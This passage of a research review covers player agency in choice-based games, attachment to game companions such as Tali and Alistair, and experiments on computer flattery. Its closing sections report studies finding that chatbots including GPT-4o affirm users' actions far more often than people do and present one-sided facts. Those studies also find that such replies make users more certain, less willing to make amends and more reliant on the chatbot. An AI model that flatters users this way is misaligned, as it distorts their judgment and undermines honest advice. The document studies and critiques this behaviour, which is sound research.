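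On three of the five statements, acknowledgement did not differ significantly from either branching or minimal feedback, although those two differed from each other. Acknowledgement can't equal both, so these results can't be taken as evidence that it equals branching. A non-significant result means only that the data could not rule out chance as the explanation of a difference, and with about fifty people in a group, a moderate difference can easily go undetected. Acknowledgement more likely falls somewhere between the two, at a point this experiment was too small to locate. To show that two versions are practically equal, researchers have to decide beforehand how small a difference is negligible and then show that the data exclude anything larger. Fendt and colleagues conclude that linear stories with feedback preserve "most of the player's sense of agency", but they publish no average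 ratings from which a reader could work out how much.

The groups were also poorly matched. Women made up 32 of the 52 branching players, but only 7 of the 54 in the acknowledgement group and 11 of the 44 in the minimal one. This is partly because Fendt and colleagues kept only the branching players who chose to search the forest, which 86% of the women did, compared with 48% of the men. The full branching group of 42 men and 37 women also matches the number who took part in the first phase, when everyone played that version and random assignment hadn't started. So the comparisons with branching may reflect who the players were as well as what they read. The comparison between the two linear versions, in which acknowledgement did badly, is less exposed to this problem.

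Fendt and colleagues acknowledge as another limitation that they presented the study as a choose-your-own-adventure, so participants probably assumed from the start that their choices counted. Telltale's opening announcement creates the same expectation. Because only the branching version contained callbacks, the experiment cannot separate the effect of a real branch from that of mentioning an earlier choice. A linear version with callbacks would have been the most useful test for game companions, which depend heavily on such mentions.

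### What else affects the feeling of influence

Players of all three versions felt more agency over some decisions, such as whether to free a captive orc, than over others, such as which weapon to take. In a follow-up by several of the same researchers, *Foreseeing Meaningful Choices* (Cardona-Rivera, Robertson and colleagues, 2014), 88 people played a new text adventure in which every choice received an immediate acknowledgement and the first four also received a callback. Three choices led to recognisably different situations, for example staying with a wounded guard or chasing the intruder. The other three changed only a detail, such as whether to pack a spellbook or a gun. Players generally reported more agency over the first kind, so acknowledging a trivial choice did not make it feel like an important one. The statistical support is weaker than it looks because the researchers settled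 the exact ranking they tested after plotting the ratings.

Players may also feel more influence when they like what happens next. Thue, Bulitko and colleagues tested this in *A Computational Model of Perceived Agency in Video Games*, a year before Fendt's experiment, with 141 students and a story made with the *Dragon Age: Origins* toolset. All the students had the same actual power over the plot. For half, a program learned each player's style and picked events to suit it. These players rated their agency at 4.05 out of 5, against 3.89 for the rest, a difference that was not significant. It became significant (4.07 against 3.78) only when the researchers regrouped the players, so that fifteen who had received suitable events by luck counted with those whose events were picked to suit them. That result is suggestive, but the groups were no longer randomly assigned.

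Written reactions can still work on players who know how little their choices change. For *Naked and on Fire*, Carstensdottir, Kleinman and colleagues (2021) interviewed 28 players about how much agency they had felt in games they chose themselves. One of them said that *Nier: Automata* "makes structurally insignificant choices feel significant" even to a player who knows they will have no major effect. Acknowledging choices is only one of several ways to create this feeling, as some players also felt considerable agency in games with a fixed story because they could fight or build as they pleased.

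All of these studies concern a sense of influence over a story, which is different from liking a character or feeling close to one. Fendt's questionnaire has no item about affection, and Stump Junkman has no companion to be fond of. The closest item was about playing again. Branching scored significantly higher on it than minimal feedback, but the difference between acknowledgement and minimal feedback was not quite significant (p = 0.060). In Thue's experiment, the players who felt more agency did not have more fun. One of Carstensdottir's interviewees gave *Mother 3* a low rating for agency but said this didn't matter, because the game had attached them to its characters very quickly. Telltale's designers apparently did not expect reactions alone to create affection. According to PC Gamer's *GDC 2013* (2013), they worried "every day" about what would happen to the story if players didn't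 care about Clementine.

### When the lines run out

Somebody has to write every reaction in a game. If a story had six choices with two options each, and every choice split the story, the writers would need 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 = 126 separate passages, and each player would read six. A linear story that acknowledges each choice needs only twelve short replies, one for each option, besides the shared text. This reduction in writing is the reason for Gaider's shell game, and Fendt and colleagues hoped to justify it.

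Even the cheaper method has to fit a budget. *Baldur's Gate II* ran to 1.2 million words, which alarmed BioWare's managers, partly because of translation costs. Gaider told Craddock that companions' stories later took up about a quarter of a game's words, and romance a tenth or at most a fifth of that quarter. In a script as long as *Baldur's Gate II*'s, that would be 30,000 to 60,000 words for all the romances together. He agreed that many complaints about the romances would disappear if they were two or three times as long, but said this was not realistic.

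Rennick and Roberts are more hopeful, because conversation is quite predictable. In a collection of recorded telephone calls, people met an opinion with immediate agreement 53% of the time and with rejection 1% of the time, so a writer who prepares for a few kinds of reply will cover most cases. But a character who always agrees in the same words soon sounds scripted. Anyone who greets Linus in *Stardew Valley* every day for eight weeks will hear some of his lines many times, and companions in *Baldur's Gate II* eventually run out of timed conversations. Replaying a game also exposes the script, because a player who picks the other option may get the same result. Mawhorter and colleagues mention that David Cage, the designer of *Heavy Rain*, asked people to play it only once.

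A language model composes its reply after the user has typed something, so it needs no menu, and each extra acknowledgement costs its developer almost nothing. Rennick and Roberts note that researchers have proposed using such models for game dialogue for this reason. The model may overuse the same phrases, and it can accurately refer back to an earlier exchange only if that exchange is still available to it, though a warm model can seem personal even without memory. But a user can bring up the same bad week every evening for a year and receive a suitable answer each time, whereas a game companion eventually repeats her lines, which reminds the player that somebody wrote them. The players in Fendt's study read at most six acknowledgements before the story ended, far too few to show what happens to people who receive them every day.

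## How players become attached to game characters

Researchers who study affection for game characters have mostly questioned people who already feel it, so they have learned much more about what attachment is like than about what produces it.

### What players report feeling

In *Exploring Emotional Attachment to Game Characters*, Bopp, Müller and colleagues (2019) asked 213 players about characters they were particularly fond of and sorted the answers into seven forms of attachment. Some players are excited by how well a character performs in play. Others admire a character as a role model, have a crush on them, treat them as a trusted close friend or worry deeply about their well-being. Because all of these count as attachment, a single question about it can lump together very different feelings.

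In *I Harbour Strong Feelings for Tali Despite Her Being a Fictional Character*, Burgess and Jones studied what fans wrote, without being prompted by researchers, about Tali and Garrus, two aliens who fight beside Shepard, the player's character in the *Mass Effect* games. They downloaded four threads about the pair from BioWare's official forum, with about 70,000 replies from the months after *Mass Effect 2* came out in January 2010. The first Tali thread drew 9,490 replies in five days. Software picked out recurring topics, which the researchers regrouped by hand because the software could not recognise sarcasm or the fans' private jokes.

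Tali's fans wrote about their own feelings (one wanted to marry her and build a house on her home world), while Garrus's fans wrote mostly about what he and Shepard felt for each other. Burgess and Jones suggest that men and women may express attachment differently, since only a male Shepard can romance Tali and only a female one can romance Garrus. But BioWare also wrote the two romances differently, and the forum posts aren't enough to determine which explanation is right. Tali reveals that she has liked Shepard since before the second game, while Garrus doesn't seem to have considered a romance until the player brings it up. One Garrus fan admitted to being jealous of the Tali fans because of this.

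The attachment also led people to play in ways that earned them nothing in the game. Fans colored Shepard's armor to match Garrus's. One walked Shepard around a dance floor for several minutes until Garrus stood close enough to look like a partner. Another always picked Tali for a job in the final mission that other companions could do equally well, just to hear Shepard congratulate her.

A thread called "Garrus Love and Adoration" attracts people who adore Garrus, so it can't show how common such feelings are. In *Real feelings for virtual people*, Coulson, Barnett and colleagues measured players' feelings by having 74 players of *Dragon Age: Origins* rate its companions on a seven-point scale from "Hate" to "Adore or Love". The favorite, evidently Alistair, averaged 5.9, and 45% of those who rated him gave him the top rating. Players described him as an attractive, vulnerable and troubled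 hero. Women liked him far more than men did (6.7 against 4.9). These players also came from fan forums and gaming groups, so the average buyer of the game may well care less.

### Experiments that add or remove a companion

To find out what causes attachment, researchers need to change something about a character and see whether players' feelings change too. In spring 2021, a doctoral researcher did this with *Shadows of Gaki*, a short role-playing game made for the study and played by students at the University of Delaware. The player is Higra, who investigates a plague in a village. The researcher made four versions of the game and assigned players to them at random. Only two versions include Sashu, a companion who guides Higra and heals her in battle when her health runs low. Two versions, one with Sashu and one without, also tell a story in which Higra answers an emperor's call and hopes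 to find her mother.

The experiment tested whether a companion or a story comforts people who feel left out. Participants first rated their sense of belonging, then wrote about a time when they had felt rejected. They played the game for about half an hour on average and rated their belonging again. The analysis covered 344 people. The researcher treated any effect smaller than 0.35 standard deviations as practically zero, whereas Fendt's experiment had no such limit.

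| Comparison of belonging after play | p-value | Estimated effect, in standard deviations | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion or no companion | 0.353 | −0.05 | −0.20 to 0.11 |
| Story or no story | 0.333 | −0.09 | −0.24 to 0.06 |
| Both or neither | 0.568 | −0.20 | −0.46 to 0.06 |

Neither Sashu nor the story alone made a difference to players' sense of belonging. The interval for each effect lies entirely within the range treated as zero, which is evidence that neither had a meaningful effect. The comparison between players who had both and players who had neither is less precise, so it leaves open whether the two together affect belonging.

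A secondary result matters more for attachment. Players who had Sashu were no more likely than the others to report a bond with a character (p = 0.699). The researcher had improvised this measure and drew no firm conclusion from it. If the measure is roughly right, the experiment hardly tested whether attachment comforts people, because half an hour with Sashu created no extra attachment. Tali's fans had much longer to become attached, since they had known her for two long games.

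The researcher also didn't measure belonging between the essay and the game, so the results can't show whether the essay made people feel rejected or whether playing helped them recover. Belonging was slightly lower at the end than at the start (6.24 against 6.45), which might be due to the essay, frustration with an unfamiliar game or the pandemic. The researcher excluded 125 people who failed questions about what they had written or seen. Some questions had different correct answers in different versions, so the exclusions may have made the groups less alike. Many people who played without the story still reported having seen it, and the researcher wondered whether they had made one up for themselves.

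Being randomly assigned a companion raised neither players' sense of belonging nor their enjoyment. But in the same data, players who felt closer to a character reported more belonging, as did players who enjoyed the game more. In a survey, these correlations could easily be mistaken for evidence that a good companion makes people happier. Perhaps people who were already in a good mood liked everything more, including the characters.

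*It's Dangerous to Go Alone* (Whitfield, 2026), a master's thesis at Murray State University, used another purpose-built fantasy game to study players' bonds with a companion, along with loneliness and mood. Whitfield planned to randomly assign players to a version with or without the companion. The abstract gives no results, so it isn't yet clear whether the thesis supports the findings from *Shadows of Gaki*.

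Both designs remove the entire companion, including its dialogue, its company and any help in battle, so even a strong effect would not show which of these mattered. *Breaking Players' expectations* (2025) describes two experiments that come closer to answering this, because they varied the design of characters from Ubisoft's military shooter *Ghost Recon Breakpoint*. However, participants rated how intelligent and believable the characters seemed, and players can find a character believable without growing fond of it.

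### Does the approval score cause it?

None of these studies isolates the effect of the approval score. To do that, researchers could give players the same companion, lines and scenes, and vary only whether the game keeps a score and shows it. Coulson and colleagues studied a game with a visible score, but they did not record how high participants had raised it with each companion.

Indirect evidence suggests that players can become attached without an approval score. *Mass Effect 2* has no running score, but its fans wrote those 70,000 replies. In the survey by Coulson and colleagues, the second-best-liked companion in *Dragon Age: Origins* was the dog, with an average of 5.4. Players described it as unconditionally loving, so they can hardly have liked it because it was hard to win over.

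Waern's 2010 counts of Google results for each romance are weak evidence in the other direction, that players value affection more when they have to earn it. Zevran, who confesses deeper feelings only at a high level of approval, had 147,000 results, while Leliana, who falls in love easily, had 22,300. But the difference may also reflect searches for guides, since players are more likely to look for one when a companion is hard to win over, and Waern notes that most results for such searches were about game mechanics.

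When players explain their attachment, they rarely connect it to the mechanics. *He will always love me* (Zhao and Bowman, 2026) analyzed 293 written answers from Chinese players of otome games, which are romance games aimed mainly at women. The most common theme was authentic romance, in which players described the characters as responsive partners who gave them validation and support. Some players described how the games work, but largely separately from the emotional themes. Answers varied little between the most popular games.

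This does not rule out the score as a cause, because people are not always aware of what influences them. Suppose a player remembers the evening when Zevran admitted his feelings. The score determined when that scene became available, and weeks of small gains may have made it more exciting, but the player will credit Zevran. I suspect a score matters mostly indirectly, by controlling when players reach the scenes they care about. An experiment could test this by unlocking the same scenes on a timer.

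### Writing, voice and appearance

Players mostly credit the character for their attachment. Burgess and Jones quote one fan who cited "Garrus' voice, personality, and presence" and another who had fallen in love with Tali's mannerisms and accent. A player in Waern's collection credited the writer instead: "Whoever on the writing team wrote Leliana's lines: I think I love you."

A pretty face is not essential, since Tali's is always hidden behind her helmet. It is not enough either, as a Garrus fan who had flirted with Jacob, one of the human companions, found him "very pretty" but without personality. The effect of voice is harder to judge, because players hear the acting and the writing together. None of these studies compares a voiced character with a silent one who has the same lines.

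Surveys can at least compare which features go along with a good experience. *What does the perfect Companion in Games look like?* (Markus, Carolus and Wienrich, 2024) introduces the Companion Design Scale, a questionnaire that measures 20 features of a companion with 55 statements. The approval score is not one of the features. Each of the 247 German-speaking participants rated a companion they remembered playing with and said how much they had enjoyed playing with it. The most common choices included Ellie, the girl the player protects in *The Last of Us*, and Lydia, a bodyguard in *Skyrim* who tends to block the player's path. The table gives some of the correlations between features and enjoyment, along with the average ratings of Ellie and Lydia on a five-point scale.

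| Feature | Correlation with enjoying the companion | Ellie | Lydia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social relations | 0.56 | 4.55 | 2.45 |
| Emotional intelligence | 0.53 | 4.37 | 2.55 |
| Personality | 0.53 | 4.62 | 3.33 |
| Communication with the player | 0.46 | 4.58 | 2.77 |
| Relevance to gameplay | 0.44 | 4.63 | 2.55 |
| Appearance | 0.25 | 3.31 | 3.23 |

Social and emotional features correlate with enjoyment more strongly than appearance does, which fits what the fans of Tali and Garrus wrote. Markus and colleagues write that personality, emotional intelligence and social relations "strongly influence" how good players think a game is, but their data don't establish this. Participants chose companions they remembered well, and someone who loved *The Last of Us* may give Ellie high marks for everything. The researchers note that experiments are lacking. They also measured enjoyment rather than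 attachment, though the two overlap.

Coulson and colleagues tried to predict how much players liked each companion from the player's personality, their reasons for playing, and how good-looking, friendly and useful they found the companion. Looks predicted liking for three companions, and friendliness for two, including a funny, drunken dwarf. The results for usefulness are confusing. The more useful players found Alistair, the less they liked him and the less time they spent adventuring with him. The second result makes little sense and may be a quirk of the sample.

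The samples were small for this kind of analysis. Each model had eleven predictors, and fewer than forty people rated a typical companion. With those numbers, random predictors would appear to explain about 30% of the differences in liking on average. The model for Alistair explained 52%, which may reflect a real relationship, but the details deserve little trust.

### Shared time and the player's own needs

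Researchers have proposed several causes of attachment outside the character. *Start Your EM(otion En)gine* (2023), a review of work on emotion in game characters, lists repeated interaction, having to work together on tasks, and the player's belief that they affect the character. Burgess and Jones also cite a study by Mallon and Lynch in which players kept notes on their feelings while playing. These players cared about characters who responded to them and with whom they could form a deep relationship. This offers some support for reactive dialogue as a cause of affection, though the evidence is again self-reported.

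Players may have loved Tali and barely noticed Sashu because they spent more time with Tali. But people who spend fifty hours with a game usually liked it to begin with, so attachment may lead to long acquaintance as well as result from it. A better test would randomly assign players to spend either half an hour or twenty hours with the same companion. That would be expensive, which is probably why researchers keep building short games.

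A player's reasons for playing also matter, even when the character stays the same. For *Why Choose You?*, Best and Hsu (2023) surveyed 8,371 *Pokémon* players on Reddit about their starter, the creature a player chooses from three at the beginning and trains for battle. Most (76.9%) saw it as a special companion and part of the team, and another 12.5% called it the most important Pokémon in the game. About 10% saw it as no different from any other, and fewer than 1% as a burden.

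Competitive players were less attached to their starter, with 17.0% seeing it as no different from other Pokémon, compared with 7.9% of casual players. People replaying the game with extra, self-imposed rules were also more indifferent than first-time players (14.4% against 8.1%), but people replaying it just for fun were not significantly more indifferent. A player who treats the starter as a tool for winning has good reason to swap it for a stronger one. Still, the difference is modest, since more than four in five competitive players picked one of the two warm answers. Players gave these answers even though the starter does little on its own and can't act in battle without an order. When Best and Hsu asked what people considered in choosing a starter, many mentioned its looks.

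The survey measured attachment with one question and sampled only adults on Reddit, but its result agrees with a finding about *Dragon Age* players. Those who wanted to become absorbed in a world and its story liked the companions more overall (r = 0.39).

Loneliness and anxiety may also play a part. Petrova (2026), in *People with unfulfilled romantic needs form stronger attachments to fictional characters*, reports research finding that single people and those unhappy with their partners tend to have stronger romantic feelings for fictional characters. Hedrih (2024), in *Social anxiety makes young women more prone to establishing in-game romantic relationships*, describes a study of Chinese otome players in which socially anxious players were more inclined to romance the characters. Hedrih's headline presents this association as causal. Anxious people might find a scripted partner easier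 to approach, but another factor, such as having more time alone, could explain both.

*Parasocial Interactions in Otome Games*, a qualitative study of Chinese women who play these games, reports that players focus on the emotional support the male characters offer. The relationships become part of daily life through the games' interactive features and the players' own imagination, so players contribute much of the romance themselves. The relationships also affect how players think about real intimacy. The need for emotional support helps explain who becomes attached, but not why so many of the same players prefer Garrus to Jacob.

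### Players who know it is fiction

One could reasonably object that players' attachment to characters is no cause for worry because players know what they are doing. They buy a game that advertises romance, choose whom to flirt with and can stop whenever they like. Nobody deceives them about Alistair, who is a fictional character like Mr. Darcy. On this view, a designer who makes players fall in love with a character has done the job well.

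Players' accounts largely support this. Waern found that many players fall for Alistair willingly and consciously, and that this is a major part of the fun. She compares it to teenagers' crushes on pop idols, which offer a fairly safe kind of romance to people who aren't ready for a real one. The player who declared love for Leliana's writer, "even if you're a 50 year old bloke", clearly knew that her lines came from a writer.

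But the same accounts show that people who agree to a fiction may not expect how strongly they will react to it. One player had trouble sleeping after her character was unfaithful to Alistair. Another dreamed about him regularly, thought about him more than seemed healthy and wrote the sentence that became Waern's title, "I'm in love with someone that doesn't exist!!" Waern uses the word "bleed", a term from live role-playing, for emotions that pass between players and their characters. She observes that bleed can "sneak up" even on experienced players who think they are beyond such feelings. An essay in The Fandomentals describes a romance that still feels real and personal, even though the writer knows that thousands of other people have had the same one.

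Knowing that a character is fictional doesn't prevent attachment, so the objection can't assume that it does. But attachment doesn't show that the players were harmed. Most of those Waern quotes seem delighted. One felt "dirty, betrayed and angry" after accepting a bargain with Morrigan, but surprise is part of what people want from fiction, and in a sense this player got the drama they had paid for.

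The objection is weaker when a company keeps earning money from the attachment. *Dragon Age: Origins* costs the same whether or not the player falls for Alistair. Many otome games are free to start and sell things during play. *Yearning for Love*, by Buhleier, Engelstätter and Tafreschi, describes romance games for women as a profitable business in which players develop genuine feelings of love. *Getting hooked on mobile games* reports a survey of 2,045 Chinese players of gacha games, which sell random draws for characters or items. Players who felt a stronger relationship with the characters tended to be more committed to the game, especially in romance games, and more committed players tended to have a stronger intention to buy. The survey measured intentions rather than spending, and it can't show which came first.

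These players also know that the characters are invented, but they may not know how far the designers rely on their affection to sell the next draw. Choosing to play a love story doesn't mean they have consented to that use of their affection. People who open an assistant for help with a spreadsheet have agreed to even less, because they didn't ask for a relationship with a character.

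## What flattery from a computer does to people

When an assistant compliments someone who asked for help with a spreadsheet, that person has good reason to discount the compliment, since it came from a program that would probably have complimented anybody. Researchers have been testing since the 1990s whether people discount such praise. Most of the experiments suggest that people still enjoy it, and recent ones show that an agreeable chatbot can also change how people judge their own conduct.

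### Praise that people know is empty

In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) asked 41 people to do a cooperative task with a computer. Some received sincere praise from it, some flattery, and the rest generic feedback. The flattery was praise that didn't depend on how well people did, and those who received it knew this. They still reported a better mood than the generic group, thought they had performed better, and rated the interaction and the computer more highly.

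They also responded much like the people who received sincere praise. But each group had only about fourteen people, so the experiment is better evidence that empty praise works than that sincerity doesn't matter.

A companion experiment measured what people do for a computer as well as how they feel about it. Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, gave 76 people a task in which the computer appeared to search the web for them. Half got very useful information and the rest got mediocre information. In a second task, people could make as many or as few color comparisons on the screen as they liked, supposedly to help the computer match its palette to human perception. Half of them did this on the same machine, and the others moved to an identical one.

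Among people who had received good help, those who stayed with the same computer did 11.0 comparisons on average, while those who moved to another did 5.9. Those who stayed also spent longer on the task (104 seconds against 60) and felt happier. Fogg and Nass say they did better work too, with 4.47 correct answers against 3.19, but if those answers came out of all the comparisons, they got a smaller share right. After mediocre help, people who stayed made more mistakes than those who moved, which Fogg and Nass call retaliation. The participants behaved a little like game companions whose approval score the machine had raised or lowered by what it did for them.

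Gerritsen, Gagnon and colleagues (2012), in *I'd Like to Introduce You to My Desktop*, tried to reproduce this on a modern computer. Psychology students ranked seven items by their usefulness for surviving in a desert. For some students, the program seemed to search a large database for 22 seconds and then displayed relevant facts. For others, it seemed to search for two seconds and then displayed trivia, such as the poor sales of early flashlights. It then gave everyone a score fixed in advance, 47 out of 50 in the helpful version and 13 in the unhelpful one, so the helpful computer was also the flattering one. When the students could rank colors as a favor to the computer, those who had used the helpful version did no more favors for it than the others did.

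Gerritsen and colleagues suggest that students who grew up with computers may no longer respond to them as people did in 1997, but their experiment is weak evidence for this. It omitted the original study's main comparison, between a computer that had helped and an identical one that had not. The researchers also excluded seven students who had done very many favors, and the other 54 varied so much that a difference as large as the original one would have been statistically significant only about one time in three. Reciprocity toward computers therefore remains uncertain, because one small experiment found evidence of it and another small one did not.

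### Praise inside games

Few experiments have tested praise inside games, and their results are mixed. Prook, Janssen and Gualeni (2015), in *The Negative Effects of Praise and Flattery*, added spoken compliments to *Airport Mania 2*, a casual game about directing planes. While half of the 42 participants played, a researcher secretly triggered a synthetic voice that said things like "Amazing!" and "Very Smart!" every 15 seconds. Nobody noticed that the voice was not part of the game.

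The praised players didn't like the game any more than the others did, and their mood afterwards was no better. They also scored about 3% lower in the main session. Prook and colleagues suggest that the praise made players self-conscious or reduced their motivation, but the experiment provides no way to tell these explanations apart. The drop in scores is also less certain than it looks, because the analysis treated every attempt at a level as a separate observation even though the same 42 people made all of them.

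*Exploring the Effects of Encouragement in Educational Games* (Kao and Harrell, 2016) describes a much larger experiment, which used text. In it, 662 people played *Mazzy*, a game in which players get through mazes by writing short programs. Every 30 seconds, one group saw a positive line such as "You're doing well", another saw a negative one, and a third saw a neutral one such as "You're doing average", regardless of how well they were doing. A fourth group saw no text. The groups completed about the same number of levels. Players who saw positive text had a better time than those who saw negative text, but Kao and Harrell report no question on which positive text did significantly better than no text. Neutral text did so on several questions, including how much people enjoyed the game.

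One player wrote that the praise "made me smile a bit even though I knew I was doing terrible", which is close to what Fogg and Nass found. But many players who got past the halfway point called it "fake". The mazes were getting harder, and the cheerful messages made the frustration worse. Praise that doesn't depend on performance apparently pleases people more when their experience doesn't contradict it.

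Praise seems more effective when it is compared with criticism than when it is compared with no feedback. In *How feedback boosts motivation and play in a brain-training game*, Burgers, Eden and colleagues (2015) had a cartoon owl give 157 people false feedback on a card-matching game. Players told they had done well felt more competent and more in control than those told they had done badly, which increased their motivation to play for its own sake. Players told they had done badly were keener to play again at once, presumably to repair the result. The experiment had no group without feedback, so it can't show whether the praise raised motivation or the criticism lowered it.

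In other games, positive feedback made players feel better but did not improve their play. In *Feedback and Timing in a Crowdsourcing Game* (2016), players told 90% or 100% of the time that they were right felt more able to master the game than players told so 50% of the time, but performed no better. *Game Changers* (2026) reports that players of a virtual-reality pointing game favored checkmarks as feedback even though the checkmarks had a measurable cognitive drawback.

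The praise in these experiments came from a voice, a caption or an owl that the player had only just met, not from a companion. The experiments therefore can't show how much Alistair's approval matters to someone who has traveled with him for forty hours.

### How often assistants take the user's side

An assistant can flatter people about much more than a score, because users tell it about their quarrels, plans and mistakes, and it can approve of what they did. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, measured how often this happens. They gave three collections of messages to 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and used a language model to classify the replies. They then calculated how many replies affirmed the user's action, as a share of those that explicitly took a position on it.

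- The first collection had 3,027 requests for advice. People who answered such requests affirmed the action 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48% higher.
- The second had 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues chose only posts whose author had lost the vote, which sets the human rate at zero. The models affirmed the author's action in 51% of cases.
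- The third had 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The models affirmed 47% of these.

The paper reports that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This appears to be a difference in percentage points, because it matches the average of 48, 51 and 47, and a relative increase over zero is undefined. If so, the headline figure understates the contrast for ordinary advice, where the models would have affirmed about 87% of actions, more than twice the human rate.

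In one of the exchanges The Decoder recounts, someone asked whether it had been all right to hang their trash on a tree in a park that had no trash cans. The top answer on Reddit explained that parks omit cans because visitors are supposed to take their trash home. GPT-4o's answer called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

Models newer than GPT-4o have the same tendency. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini on multiple-choice questions where the user had already stated an opinion. A model that ignored the opinion would match it about half the time. With no special instructions, GPT-5.4-mini matched it 72% to 80% of the time, depending on the set of questions.

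### What approval does to people in a conflict

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments, with analysis plans recorded in advance, on a total of 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four conflicts adapted from Reddit, then read a reply that either endorsed what they had done or agreed with Reddit users that it was wrong. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like, and the second varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it.

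In the third experiment, people recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic model on each rating, in points on a seven-point scale, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Rating | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
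|---|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | +0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 (0.14 to 0.79) | +0.68 (0.33 to 1.02) | +0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |
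| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 (0.23 to 0.98) | +0.68 (0.26 to 1.09) | +0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |
| Would return with similar questions | +0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | +0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

Sycophantic replies made people feel more strongly that they were in the right, less willing to apologize or make amends, and more favorable toward the adviser. The effects on judgment were smaller in the live chat, perhaps because people already had firm views about their own quarrels, but their conviction that they were right still rose by about 25% and their willingness to make amends fell by about 10%. Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had read the critical reply, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the sycophantic one. These messages are the closest the experiments come to measuring behavior,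 since the other results are ratings and intentions.

Neither a warm tone nor being told that an AI wrote the reply made a significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. People trusted the supposed AI less than the supposed human and rated its advice lower, but the flattery affected their judgment just as much. Labeling a chatbot as an AI, or making it sound colder, would therefore probably do little to protect its users.

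These figures compare the effects of an approving adviser with those of a disapproving one. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition because they found that people often took neutral replies as quiet approval. So the experiments can't show how much of each difference comes from the flattery and how much from the criticism, which may have made people feel guiltier or like the adviser less. Participants who felt more certain they were right were also not necessarily wrong. Reddit users had already judged the person to be in the wrong in the imagined conflicts, but some participants in the live chats may have been in the right.

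### One-sided facts and validation

Agreement could influence people because they enjoy hearing it or because of the arguments that come with it. Experiments on political opinions have separated the two. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people talked briefly with chatbots. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with a version of GPT-4o that validated their view, one that questioned it or one with no special instructions. A control group chatted about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

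The sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the disagreeable ones did the reverse. People preferred the sycophantic chatbots and chose to use them. People who had used the sycophantic chatbots also rated themselves above average more often on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

In the third experiment, 1,183 people talked to GPT-5, Claude or Gemini. Some of the chatbots gave facts on the topic, while others only validated the user or only disagreed. One-sided facts drove the change in attitudes, while validation made the conversations more enjoyable. Removing an assistant's compliments but leaving its selective evidence would make the assistant less pleasant to use and might hardly reduce its effect on opinions.

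Even a careful reasoner can go wrong with selected facts. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) points out that a chatbot is likely to respond affirmatively whether a user asks if movies are getting longer or if they are getting shorter. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a user is 70% sure they are getting longer, and the chatbot offers three independent facts, each twice as likely to hold if that is true. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, the odds are multiplied by two for each fact:

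$$\frac{0.7}{0.3} \times 2^3 = \frac{56}{3}$$

Suppose a user is 70% confident in an opinion, and a chatbot gives three good facts that support it. The user's confidence rises to about 95%. But if the chatbot would have found three equally good facts for the opposite view had the user leaned that way, its answer reflects only the user's opinion, and the user should have stayed at 70%. Even a user with no vanity can make this mistake, because it comes from treating selected facts as a fair sample.

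Users seem to have trouble noticing the selection. Rathje and colleagues found that people saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Participants in Cheng's experiments likewise often called sycophantic models "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the experiment that varied the source, flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. Players who hear Alistair's approval know that the game has given him tastes of his own, but users who take an assistant for a neutral judge have less reason to allow for its leanings.

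### Three weeks of agreement

Each of these experiments lasted one sitting. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. One group did not use an AI. The others discussed personal problems in twelve sessions with a version of GPT-4o that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging. The researchers had to run the neutral version's answers through the model a second time to remove leftover validation.

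People felt more understood by the sycophantic version than by the neutral one, and the feeling grew over the three weeks, even though the program kept no memory of earlier sessions. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the AI as to friends and family. They also reported slightly less satisfaction with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. These effects are small, around a fifth of a standard deviation.

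Some earlier findings look weaker against the neutral version, which is a milder comparison. After three weeks of validation, people were not significantly more likely to rate themselves above the average person, unlike those in Rathje's experiments. The boost to self-regard may fade, or it may depend on the topic. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic version did not make them blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. Blaming someone else is different from feeling in the right, so this result doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues, but it does suggest that some of the gap they measured came from the disapproving reply.

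### Liking an adviser without following it

People may like a flattering adviser more without obeying it more. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn’t Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) reports four experiments by the psychologist Sidney Scott-Sharoni. In the first, people answered trivia questions, saw an AI's answer and decided whether to change their own. The more humanlike they found the AI, the less often they changed their answer. In the second, people heard from an AI voice before making moral decisions, such as what to do when a restaurant had undercharged them. They liked the humanlike voice better but listened more to the robotic one.

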